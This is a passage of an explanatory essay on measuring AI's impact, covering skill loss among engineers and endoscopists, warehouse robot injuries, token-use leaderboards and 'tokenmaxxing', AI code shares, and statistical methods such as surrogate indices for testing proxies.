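| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
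| Left all the code to it | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then left the code to it | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The seven engineers who asked the AI only about concepts scored almost as well as the people without AI, and finished about three minutes sooner. Using AI this way may save some time without giving up the learning. But the groups were tiny, and because people chose their own approach, these seven may already have been better or more curious programmers.

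The four who left everything to the assistant saved about 5.5 minutes compared with working by hand. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what they would need to know later. Suppose an engineer who delegates the work would have to spend 25 minutes learning the library if the program broke. Delegating then saves time on average only if the chance of the program breaking is below 22%. It is probably worthwhile for a program she will use once and throw away, but not for software she will maintain for years, where mistakes she fails to notice could add to the time lost.

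People don't have to keep every skill. Few office workers can calculate a square root by hand, and hardly any suffer for it. Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of their quiz partly because AI makes it less important to remember exact commands. They were more concerned about reading and debugging, skills engineers need to check AI-written code. If a company expects its junior engineers to become its next reviewers, any loss of debugging skill among them will eventually worsen the review bottleneck that AI coding tools have already created.

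Their study is also limited because it quizzed the engineers minutes after the task, didn't measure what they remembered a month later, and used an older chatbot rather than an agent that can do the whole job itself. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, objects to people treating the research as proof that AI makes users slower and dumber. The study doesn't show that, because the AI group was no slower and lacked knowledge of a library that nobody in either group had known an hour before.

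Failing to learn a skill is different from losing one. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which AI helped consultants without technical training do data science, but the new abilities disappeared when the AI was taken away. Those consultants ended up no worse than they had started, and a company that keeps paying for the tool may be content with that. Most of the junior software developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning with AI tended to be shallower. Their accounts are useful but weak evidence, since programmers have also misjudged how much time AI saves them.

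The support agents are a counterexample, because they apparently learned from the AI system. When it went down for a while, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before it arrived, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. They probably learned partly because they saw good replies all day and had to decide whether each one suited the customer, which is more like studying worked examples than handing over the job.

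Experienced people could lose skills too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel with a camera). In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks polyps on the screen, which was meant to improve detection, not to save time. The system was used only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

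The share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth that could become cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4% when they worked without AI. The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI may become less focused and less motivated when they work without it.

But the detection rate with the AI switched on was only 25.3%, below the 28.4% from before the system arrived. In 20 earlier randomised trials, AI had raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If only the doctors' unaided skill had changed, the AI would probably have made up for more of the loss. Something else may therefore have lowered detection whether or not the AI was on.

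A heavier workload is a plausible explanation for the fall in detection. Poland suspended its national screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each examination took. The new patients may also have been less likely to have growths. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex, but more than a third of cases had no recorded reason for the examination.

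Other details make a lasting loss of skill uncertain. The number of advanced growths found per examination didn't change, and three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, finds a "reassuring signal" in that study's results. Budzyń and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials. Their finding is a good reason to keep testing doctors without AI, but it isn't strong enough to justify assuming that AI makes them worse.

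Loss of skill is a concern in mammography too. MASAI followed one round of screening by radiologists who had trained without AI. If years of reading with AI weakened their judgement, or kept the next generation from developing it, a single-round trial would not detect this. More cancers would then be missed, long after the hospital had recorded the reduction in readings.

### When someone else pays for the speed

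Warehouse robots can bring shelves to workers, who then pick out the items customers have ordered. This spares them long walks and heavy lifting, but also lets them pick faster and makes each hour more repetitive. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023) compared injuries at warehouses with and without robots. The study used data from more than 140 Amazon sites, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

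George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that robots in warehouses were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, made people miss work. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties but no days off. The increase in non-severe injuries was especially sharp in busy periods such as the winter holidays and Amazon's Prime Day sale.

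The effect on total injuries depends on how common each kind was before robots. If a warehouse without robots had 10 severe and 10 non-severe injuries a year, with robots it would have 6 severe and about 18 non-severe, raising the total from 20 to about 24. The total would fall only if severe injuries had outnumbered non-severe ones by almost two to one. Even a higher total could be an improvement if one considers a broken leg much worse than a strained wrist.

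Other counts seem to contradict the fall in severe injuries. OnLabor, a blog about labour law, cites a report of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, more than 54% higher than the rate at its other sites. Different definitions of "serious" may explain part of the conflict. Reveal's *What are injury rates like at Amazon warehouses?* (2020), an investigation based on internal records, counts an injury as serious if it leads to time off or restricted duties. By that definition, many of the sprains that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe would be serious. Raw rates can also differ because sites vary in size, workforce or the goods they handle.

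Which injuries a company counts also affects what its managers see. Many companies already track injuries that keep people off work. That measure suited warehouses where the main dangers were falls and heavy loads, but at a robotic site it would show fewer accidents even as strained wrists and backs became more common.

Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to the faster pace of work. This fits with the peaks in busy periods and with online posts in which workers at robotic sites described targets two to three times as high as elsewhere. Workers at these sites also described the work as less exhausting. People who post about their jobs may not be typical, and because Amazon didn't choose at random which warehouses got robots, other differences between the sites could explain some of the pattern.

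Differences in how managers treat injured workers could also affect these figures. If managers at robotic sites were more willing to offer light duties, some injuries would be counted as non-severe instead of severe without anyone being safer. However, if there were 10 injuries of each kind, moving 4 from severe to non-severe would explain only about half of the increase in non-severe injuries.

If pace is the main cause, the company could keep the robots and much of the extra output but lower its peak targets or rotate workers between tasks. It has little incentive to do so as long as workers bear most of the harm. A strained wrist may never appear in a report of lost days, and the worker may leave before it becomes a lasting injury. Greenwood points out that companies also lose money when people can't do their jobs. A company that counted light duties, treatment and early departures as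 costs of each extra item picked would know better how fast the work should go.

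## Do token counts, code volume and falling prices show that AI is making progress?

Many companies and laboratories judge their progress with AI by how much they use it, how much of their code it writes or how cheap it has become. These figures are good evidence that AI use is spreading and that the same amount of use costs less, but much weaker evidence that customers get better products or that research moves faster.

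| Figure | What it counts | Who usually counts it | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token use | Text that a model reads and writes | The employer or the seller of the model | Productive use of AI |
| Share of code written by AI | Code that came from a model | The company that owns the code | Faster software development |
| Share of research led by AI | Work that a rater thinks AI directed | The laboratory that makes the AI | Faster research |
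| Price per token | Dollars per unit of text | The seller | Cheaper useful work |

Most of the people who publish these figures either sell AI or have to justify buying it. Their figures may still be accurate, but outsiders can rarely check them.

### Token leaderboards

A token is a piece of text that a language model processes as a unit. OpenAI puts its average length at about four characters, according to Infobae's *Amazon le pidió a sus ingenieros que dejen de usar tanta IA* (2026). Sellers usually charge for each token the model reads or writes, so they count tokens carefully. The count is a good measure of how much processing a customer has bought.

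Token count is a poor measure of how much work got done. Suppose an AI agent completes a job in 20 steps, adding 1,000 tokens at each step and rereading the whole conversation every time. It processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 20,000 at the last, or 210,000 in all. An engineer who splits the same job into two conversations of 10 steps each uses only 110,000 tokens, and so ranks lower on a leaderboard of token use despite getting the same work done.

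In the spring of 2026, leaderboards ranking employees by token use spread through large companies. An employee at Meta built one that gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend", and took it down after it attracted attention. Disney had one for about 4,800 technology staff, with targets and streaks. At Writer, an AI company, the top users got applause on the office chat and sometimes a gift card. One Writer employee used nearly 11 billion tokens in March, which cost more than $50,000. At four characters a token and 3,000 characters a page, that is about 15 million pages, so people can have read hardly any of it.

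The chip maker Nvidia profits when people process more tokens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that he would be "deeply alarmed" if a developer earning $500,000 a year didn't use at least $250,000 worth of tokens, according to Mint's *Amazon warns engineers against ‘tokenmaxxing’*.

Running up one's token count soon became known as tokenmaxxing. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce deliberately wasted tokens because they treated the usage figures as targets. Amazon employees made a leaderboard, KiroRank, that scored people on their use of Kiro, the company's AI tool for developers. Some set agents to work on pointless tasks to climb the ranking. Others reportedly inflated their counts with MeshClaw, an internal agent that can release code and post messages (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*).

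Amazon closed KiroRank in May. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to HR Brew.

Fortune (2026) treats KiroRank as a case of Goodhart's law, though one that took unusually little formal pressure. Amazon said the leaderboard was a trial version it had never approved. But the company also wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, and employees who felt watched may not have asked whether the leaderboard was official. The press reports don't establish how many employees inflated their counts, or by how much.

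Uber had spent its 2026 budget for Claude Code by April, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026). (Mint describes this as Uber's entire AI budget.) Spending a year's budget in four months is three times the planned rate. In May, Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the link between higher token use and useful features for customers was "not there yet". Tech Times UK points out that the overspend doesn't show the money was wasted, because adoption had grown faster than Uber forecast. Macdonald's remark is more worrying, though it could mean either that there was little benefit or that Uber couldn't trace it.

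Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineers' work, found that the heaviest AI users consumed about ten times as many tokens as average but were only twice as productive, according to TechRadar's *Amazon workers are apparently 'tokenmaxxing' AI platforms to hit arbitrary usage targets*. Whether the extra tokens are worth buying depends on their price. Suppose an average engineer produces work worth $15,000 a month and uses $300 of tokens. A heavy user then costs an extra $2,700 and produces an extra $15,000 of work, so the company comes out ahead. If average use costs $3,000 a month, the same extra work costs $27,000 and the company loses money. Heavy users may also have been more productive before they had AI, in which case the extra tokens added less output than the comparison suggests.

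### Amazon's memo

On 27 October 2026, Amazon published a memo that it had circulated to its software engineers in September. The company called token use, adoption rates and counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" measures because they are disconnected from what matters. It warned that turning these measures into targets could raise costs and make software needlessly complicated, and said it was best to judge people by long-term outcomes.

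Amazon kept the measures, however, for two reasons reported in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026). The company said that long-term outcomes arrive late and are hard to trace to a cause, and that the flawed measures had so far correlated well with the outputs that matter. Engineers could therefore still use them, with care, when thinking about their careers and their organisation's performance. Amazon didn't specify whether the figures count in formal reviews or promotions.

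It is consistent for Amazon to call a measure broken and then explain why it will keep using it, although Infobae finds this striking. A correlation can help managers decide where to look without being a good reason to reward people for raising the number. Amazon advised managers to look at teams around the 10th percentile of AI adoption, to find out why they used it so little, and around the 90th, to check whether they were delivering correspondingly more. That is a sensible way to use a proxy, because its errors are likely to be largest among the highest scorers.

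Amazon also told engineers that if AI doesn't help with their work, this is "a finding, not a failing", and that they should document the reasons. Engineers may not be fully reassured, since a low figure still draws their manager's attention to them.

The claim that the measures correlate well with important outputs is harder to accept. Amazon argued that the teams that had embraced AI most were delivering more, while those that weren't adopting AI "or increasing output metrics" were falling behind. If those output metrics are counts of code changes, Amazon is using one flawed measure to support another. Agents consume many tokens and write a lot of code, so the two counts would rise together whether or not customers benefited. The best teams may also have been the first to adopt AI.

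Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing division, prefers to measure what its vice-president Marc Brooker calls "feature velocity". This covers product launches and successful changes to software already in use, according to Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive*. It is a better measure than token use because it comes later in the process and excludes failed changes. It is still a proxy, since customers may ignore a new feature, and a team under pressure can split one feature into three launches.

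Amazon has also adopted a measure called "normalised deployments". Tilo describes it as tracking engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, while the Miami Herald describes it as code that ships. The number of engineers and the amount of code could easily change at different rates, since a company could double its released code with the same number of regular users.

Microsoft has given each division a token budget since July and made a cheaper model the default. Budgets discourage the waste that leaderboards encouraged, but a low token count is no better a goal than a high one. An engineer near her limit might skip a $3 automated check and so miss a fault that takes two days to repair.

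### When an early count is useful

A new tool can't have improved a team's work if nobody on the team has opened it. A manager can learn this in the first week, whereas customers' reactions may take a year. A low usage count is more informative than a high one because it rules out most of the possible gain, while a high count only leaves that gain possible.

Early usage counts are particularly useful when benefits take time to build. At the company that set out to double its merged pull requests, most of the gain came only after months of using the AI tools. A manager who looked only at the first month's output might have cancelled the tools, but figures on who was using them and how often could have given her a reason to wait.

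Some enthusiasts go further and accept waste as part of learning. Sonya Huang, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, defended token rankings as an imperfect way to turn adoption into a game. Writer's chief executive, May Habib, conceded that people can manipulate the count and that some use is worthless, but said that was fine. Accepting waste is reasonable while tokens are cheap and most staff have barely tried the tools. It is less reasonable when one person's monthly bill passes $50,000, or when almost everyone already uses AI and the ranking can only push them to use more.

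Tom's Hardware distinguishes adoption, which it considers a lasting source of demand, from intensity of use, which people can game. A count of weekly users can't exceed the number of people, because each person counts once however many tokens she uses. Someone can still meet a weekly-use target by asking a chatbot one idle question every Monday.

### The share of code that AI writes

Jacobs reported in *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* that, by May 2025, AI had suggested more than 30% of the code Google's developers accepted. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

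These two figures can't be used to compare the companies fairly, because they are a year apart and count code at different stages. For example, a developer can accept ten suggested lines and rewrite eight of them before anyone merges the result.

Neither share shows how much the companies produced. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a week by hand, and AI now writes 80% of its code. If the staff still write 1,000 lines, the team produces 5,000. If the team still produces 1,000 lines, the staff write only 200. If people write *h* lines and AI's share is *s*, the total is *h*/(1 − *s*), so an 80% share is consistent with either a fivefold increase in output or no increase.

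The share can also rise because the code gets worse. In the version where the team still produces 1,000 lines, the AI writes 800 and the staff write 200. If the AI starts using twice as many lines to do the same thing, it writes 1,600 and its share rises from 80% to 89%, although the program does nothing new. AWS has itself criticised lines of code as a simplified measure that treats software like goods on an assembly line. Even if the extra code is good, much of the gain can disappear before release, as the GitHub data showed.

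Companies also report how much time AI has saved. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in 2024 that an AI assistant had cut the average time to upgrade an application from 50 developer-days to a few hours and saved the equivalent of 4,500 developer-years. But the assistant saved time only on upgrades that developers would otherwise have done by hand. If Amazon would have left half of the upgrades undone, the saving was only about 2,250 developer-years. The other half may still be valuable, because up-to-date software is often safer.

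### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026, Anthropic put the share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. This is closer to the goal than a share of code, because it concerns who directs the work and not just who types it. But deciding who led a project takes judgement, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. Having people rate a random sample of the same projects without knowing the models' answers would show how much the figure depends on the rater.

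In the same month, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This can be consistent with the rise from 1% to 26%. If the 26% of the work that Claude does used to take 26% of the researchers' time and now takes none, and everything else takes as long as before, then by Amdahl's law research would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half of the work without needing any of anyone's time.

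The true effect could be smaller than 35%. People still have to supervise the work Claude leads, and experiments wait for scarce computing power however quickly someone writes the code. Claude may also lead some projects that nobody would otherwise have done. If researchers lead 74 projects, as before, and Claude leads 26 of these additional ones, its share is 26% even though the original 74 go no faster. The effect could also be larger, because Claude can speed up projects that people lead.

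AI may have sped up research at Anthropic substantially even without a sustained doubling. A laboratory that moved 50% faster for several years would gain a great deal without meeting that standard. But the finding does mean that nobody should read "80% of code" or "26% of research" as a measure of speed.

### The price of a token and the price of a finished task

Sellers have cut the price of tokens many times, but few customers want tokens for their own sake. What a customer pays for a finished task also depends on how many tokens each attempt uses and how often an attempt succeeds. If failed attempts are simply repeated until one works, and each has the same chance of success, the average price of a completed task is

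(price per token × tokens per attempt) / success rate

In an invented example, a company replaces its model with a newer one that costs less per token but uses many more tokens to reason.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 | −80% |
| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 200,000 | +900% |
| Cost per attempt | $0.20 | $0.40 | +100% |
| Success rate | 40% | 90% | +125% |
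| Cost per completed task | $0.50 | $0.44 | −11% |
| Cost per completed task, with a $5 human check of each attempt | $13.00 | $6.00 | −54% |

The seller could truthfully advertise an 80% price cut even though each attempt costs the customer twice as much. Neither figure includes most of the benefit, which comes from the time people save when fewer attempts fail. If the new model had succeeded only 50% of the time, a completed task would have cost $0.80, excluding the human check, which is 60% more than with the old model.

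*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, November 2025) tracks the price of reaching a given level of performance, which is a better measure than the price of a token because it holds quality constant. Using current and past prices for running AI models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the researchers found that this price fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year for leading models in areas such as mathematics and software engineering. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open models, where competition should already keep profit margins low, and divided out the falling price of hardware. That left an improvement of about a factor of 3 a year.

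If prices fall by a factor of 5 each year, a test that cost $100 to run would cost $20 a year later and $4 the year after. This is strong evidence that old capabilities get cheaper. But Gundlach and colleagues stress that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has come from models that cost more to run. A customer who always moves to the best model may never pay less, though she gets more for her money. Benchmark questions are also only a proxy for paid work, and the price of running them leaves out the cost of checking answers.

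The trend in the price of a completed task is much less settled. Zhu (August 2026) cautions that even whether the price rises or falls depends on the period measured. If the price were $0.80, $0.40, $0.50 and $0.60 in four successive quarters, an analyst could honestly report either a 25% fall since the first quarter or a 50% rise since the second. Publishing the whole series is safer. Keeping the set of tasks the same is also safer, because people who get a better model tend to give it harder jobs.

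Higher bills don't necessarily mean that AI has become less efficient, though press coverage can be misleading here too. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs*, token prices are falling while the cost of completing a task rises, because AI companies are replacing flat subscriptions with charges for use. That is a problem for customers' budgets, but a change in how sellers charge can raise bills even if a task needs no more computing than before. Some customers can't tell whether efficiency has changed. In leaked audio from June, executives at the consulting firm Accenture admitted that nobody could reliably predict what a task would cost or say whether it had been worth the money.

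### Costs that the figures leave out

In *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (2018), Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues called for fuller accounts of progress. They argued that the field reported how well its systems performed but usually neglected the resources they required, including data, expert knowledge, human oversight, software, computing, hardware and development time. They added that different people provide these resources at different points in a system's life.

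They proposed counting an advance as progress if it expands the Pareto surface, the set of options that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. Suppose one support system solves 70% of problems at $0.10 each and another solves 80% at $0.30. A new system that solves 80% at $0.20 expands the surface because it solves as many problems as the second system for less money. A system that solves 85% at $2 also expands it, because no other system reaches 85%, although few companies may want it. A system that solves 75% at $0.40 does not, because the second system solves more problems for less money.

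That verdict can change when we count another resource, such as human labour. If the second system needs a person to check every reply and the 75% system doesn't, some companies would be right to choose the 75% system, even though it looked worthless before. A user with consistent preferences over all these dimensions can combine them into a single score, but another user's score may rank the systems differently. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied the approach to the game-playing programs descended from AlphaGo, which beat leading human players at the board game Go, and to systems that play Atari video games.

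The field has since adopted part of the proposal. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems on puzzles, publishes the cost per task alongside the score, and Gundlach and colleagues could build their dataset because others had recorded prices. But seven years after the proposal, they still saw a need to recommend that evaluators publish what a benchmark costs to run.

Progress on the burden AI places on people has been slower, partly because no seller bills for it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, complained in September about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with extra work to review. Suppose an engineer spends $2 on tokens and ten minutes producing a long document, and six colleagues each spend 20 minutes working out that they don't need it. The company's AI dashboard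 would record a $2 expense and one active user, but not the two hours her colleagues lost.

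## How can a proxy be tested before a system is optimised for it?

The most useful test of a proxy is whether past changes that raised it also improved the goal. Many companies only check whether the proxy and the goal are correlated, which is a weaker test. For example, a team might treat time spent on a website as a proxy for keeping users because people who spend more time there are more likely to keep using it. But that correlation comes from comparing different people, and the team needs to know how changing the website affects the same people.

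### An average that rises while users leave

In this invented example, a service has 800 loyal users, who spend 60 minutes a day on it, and 200 wavering users, who spend 20. After a redesign, the loyal users spend 10 minutes more a day and are as likely to stay as before. The wavering users find the new version confusing and spend 5 minutes less, and the share still using the service six months later falls from 60% to 40%.

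| | Loyal | Wavering | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Change in minutes a day | +10 | −5 | +7 |
| Still there after six months, old version | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Still there after six months, new version | 95% | 40% | 84% |

Average time rises by 7 minutes, and the service loses 40 users. In the old data, 40 extra minutes were associated with a retention rate 35 percentage points higher, or about 0.9 points a minute. An analyst who relied on that pattern would have expected the redesign to keep about 61 more users.

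Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A surrogate is a short-run measure that stands in for a later outcome, and the paradox occurs when a change raises a surrogate that goes with better outcomes but makes the outcome worse. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, describe a version much like this one at a streaming service. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) adds that the paradox can occur even if raising the surrogate improves the outcome on average. In the example, spending more time didn't cause anyone to leave. The redesign added time for people who were staying anyway and cut it for people who might leave.

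*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) repeats three conditions that together rule out the paradox. People with a higher surrogate must tend to have better outcomes. The change must raise the surrogate across its whole range, not just on average. Among people with the same surrogate value, those who got the change must do at least as well as those who didn't. The redesign fails the second condition, because everyone used to spend more than 18 minutes a day and now only 80% do. The team could have seen this in the first week by looking at light and heavy users separately. The third condition is harder to check because it involves the long-run outcome.

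### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several short-run measures, because a single one can miss much of a change's long-run effect. An analyst starts with past records of both the short-run measures and the long-run outcome, and fits a model that predicts the outcome from the measures. After a short experiment that records the same measures, the analyst uses the model to predict each participant's long-run outcome. The estimated long-run effect is the average prediction for the group that got the change minus the average for the group that didn't.

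In the simplest case, the analyst multiplies the change in each short-run measure by its weight in the model and adds up the results. At the support desk, past records might show that customers are 0.2 percentage points more likely to renew their contracts for each minute saved on a ticket, and 2 points less likely each time they have to write in again. The faster system saves 4 minutes a ticket but adds 0.75 repeat tickets per problem. The predicted change in the renewal rate is 4 × 0.2 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.7 percentage points, so the system scores worse on the index despite the time it saves.

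Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside County, where officials had assigned people at random, the programme raised the average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set that result aside and tried to predict it from the early data. They built their index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places, without using data on who had received training there. The table compares the index with the simpler method of assuming that the average effect so far will last.

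| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect partly faded, so the simple average after a year and a half was nearly twice the true figure. The index came close by then because it was estimated from data on how early employment relates to later employment in the other places.

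The estimate in the first row, however, was misleadingly precise. After one quarter, the index gave an effect of 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.3, which implies a confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.7 points. The true effect was far outside that interval. Sigerson and colleagues report the same problem at online platforms, where an index often gives much narrower intervals than the long-run measure would. Those intervals account for chance variation but not for the possibility that the method's assumptions are wrong. A Riverside official could not have known from the first-quarter data that she needed to wait until the sixth quarter.

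### Three assumptions

The index gives the right answer if three assumptions hold. The first is that who got the change depended only on chance and on characteristics the analyst has accounted for. Random assignment ensures this. The assumption fails if, say, managers give a new AI system to their best teams first.

The second assumption is surrogacy, which the statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989. Once an analyst knows someone's short-run measures, also knowing whether they got the change must not improve the forecast of their long-run outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) splits this into two requirements. The change must affect the outcome only through the short-run measures, and no hidden cause may affect both the measures and the outcome.

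Free time is a hidden cause of this kind. Subscribers with more of it watch more this week and are more likely to keep their subscriptions. Suppose each extra hour of viewing is associated with a 2-percentage-point higher chance of staying, but 1.5 of those points come from free time. If a new feature adds an hour to everyone's viewing, the index will predict a gain of 2 points when the real gain is 0.5. Random assignment doesn't correct this error. The experiment measures the extra hour correctly, but the index converts it into retention at a rate that includes the effect of free time, which the feature doesn't change.

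The other part of surrogacy, often called full mediation, fails when a change affects the outcome in a way that the short-run measures miss. Athey and colleagues give the example of a shop that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. If its past ads were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the item. A clickbait ad brings more clicks from people who aren't interested. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the shop's website, reduces the error because clickbait is less likely to raise both. Permanent changes are harder to handle because they can keep affecting the outcome after the short-run measures are taken. An AI system that still answers tickets in month six can win or lose customers then, regardless of how it performed in the first two weeks.

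The third assumption, comparability, is that the short-run measures predict the outcome equally well in the past records and in the new experiment. It fails if customers used to have no alternative supplier and now have three, because annoyed customers who would once have stayed can now leave.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested the second and third assumptions together, using 196 experiments at DoorDash, an American delivery company. If both assumptions held and the relationships were linear, the effects of changes would have developed over time in the same way as the underlying outcomes. They didn't, and the difference was too large to put down to chance (p = 0.00002). The test can't show which of the two assumptions was wrong.

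A company that has only the data needed to build an index can't run even this test. Athey and colleagues prove that those data can never reveal a violation of surrogacy, because they include nobody for whom the analyst knows both the treatment and the long-run outcome. The company can still calculate how large an effect the short-run measures would have to miss to change its decision. If the other assumptions hold, a failure of surrogacy can shift the estimate by at most the size of the missed effect. If renewals are predicted to fall by 0.7 points, a missed effect of up to 0.5 points either way gives a range of −1.2 to −0.2, which is still a loss. A missed effect of up to 2 points gives −2.7 to +1.3, so the company doesn't know whether it will gain or lose.

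### Learning from past experiments

Companies that run many experiments can avoid the free-time problem. Each experiment changed people's viewing at random, so its two groups had the same amount of free time on average. If the experiments that added an hour of viewing also raised retention by 0.5 points, then the right conversion rate is 0.5 points per hour. Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop where most of the experts preferred this approach to learning from ordinary records. Some non-experimental methods that researchers tried on Pandora's data got even the direction of an effect wrong.

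However, the obvious method, comparing short-run and long-run effects across many experiments, brings the same bias back. Groups in an experiment are never perfectly balanced. If one happens to contain more people with free time, its short-run viewing and long-run retention will both be higher, even if the change being tested did nothing. The comparison will pick up this shared error along with the real relationship.

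Suppose the real rate is 0.5 points an hour and the rate in ordinary records is 2. If luck accounts for half of the variance in measured viewing effects, the analyst will estimate 1.25, halfway between the two. If luck accounts for nine-tenths of it, which is plausible when most changes barely affect viewing, the estimate will be 1.85. Larger experiments reduce this error, but adding more experiments of the same size doesn't, because luck still accounts for the same share of the variance. Four times as many users in each experiment would bring the 1.25 down to 0.8.

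Analysts can check for the problem by shuffling the group assignments in the data and repeating the calculation. Shuffling removes any real effect of the changes, so any relationship that remains comes from shared error.

Analysts can also remove most of the bias by splitting each experiment's users into two random halves, because luck in one half is unrelated to luck in the other. They measure how closely viewing effects in the first half vary with retention effects in the second, then divide by how closely viewing effects in the two halves vary together. Bibaut and colleagues prove that such estimates approach the right answer as the number of experiments grows, provided the experiments aren't too weak on average. Their method also allows for some effects that bypass the main short-run measures, if other measures can stand in for those effects.

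Hartog and colleagues predict a new experiment's later effect by finding earlier experiments whose effects followed a similar path in the first weeks and seeing what happened to those effects later. They used effects from days 6 to 19 to predict the effect on day 55, always testing on the next 50 experiments in time. Their method beat two simplified versions of the surrogate index. They couldn't compare it with the full index, which needs data on individual users, because they had only the average results for each experiment's groups.

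All these methods need data from long experiments, and few companies have run enough of them. An index with ten components needs at least ten experiments, and usually many more. Without them, a biased index built from ordinary records may be the best option, and it can still lead to good decisions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared several ways of choosing which customers to target. After the first month, an index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy optimised directly for revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing policy. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between the index policy and one based on the true outcome had little statistical power.

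### Why many companies keep the simple measure

Many platforms use a short-run version of the outcome itself as the proxy, such as visits in the first two weeks to judge visits over two months. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that this proxy is often hard to improve on. One reason is that the first two weeks are part of the two months, so the two counts overlap. Another is that managers want to know why a number moved. If visits fall, a team can look for the cause, but if an index of 40 measures falls, an analyst may need a week to explain why, and managers lose trust in figures that nobody can explain.

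The Californian programme seems to contradict this, because the simple average there was wrong by a factor of almost two. But it got the direction right throughout, and platforms mostly judge a measure by the lower standard of whether it leads to the same launch decision. That standard is good enough for choosing between two rankings that cost the same to run, but not for deciding whether an expensive AI system will pay for itself.

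The simple measure is also known to work poorly in some cases. A one-week test can't count monthly users, and people book holidays too rarely for two weeks of bookings to be very informative. Short-run revenue is a poor guide where a company can raise it in ways that reduce use, which is consistent with the result on targeting. Any measure that relies on past data may be unreliable for radical changes and new products.

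### Blending a proxy with the goal

Sometimes a company can measure what it cares about during an experiment, but the effects are too small to detect. For these cases, *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) proposes a weighted average of the proxy and the "north star", the industry's term for the measure closest to success. The weights depend on how closely true effects on the two have matched in past experiments, and on how precisely the new experiment measures each.

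Chou blended a proxy, clicks, with the north star metric, plays, using data from 15 Netflix tests of 50 new versions. About 60% of the versions had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but only 25% did on plays. With fewer than about 2 million people in each group, the best blend used clicks alone. At 5 million, the typical size, clicks had 52% of the weight, and at 25 million plays had about 90%. By Chou's estimates, the blend beat either measure alone whenever both had some weight. These expected returns come from a statistical model and weren't measured after launch, and plays are themselves a proxy for whether people keep subscribing.

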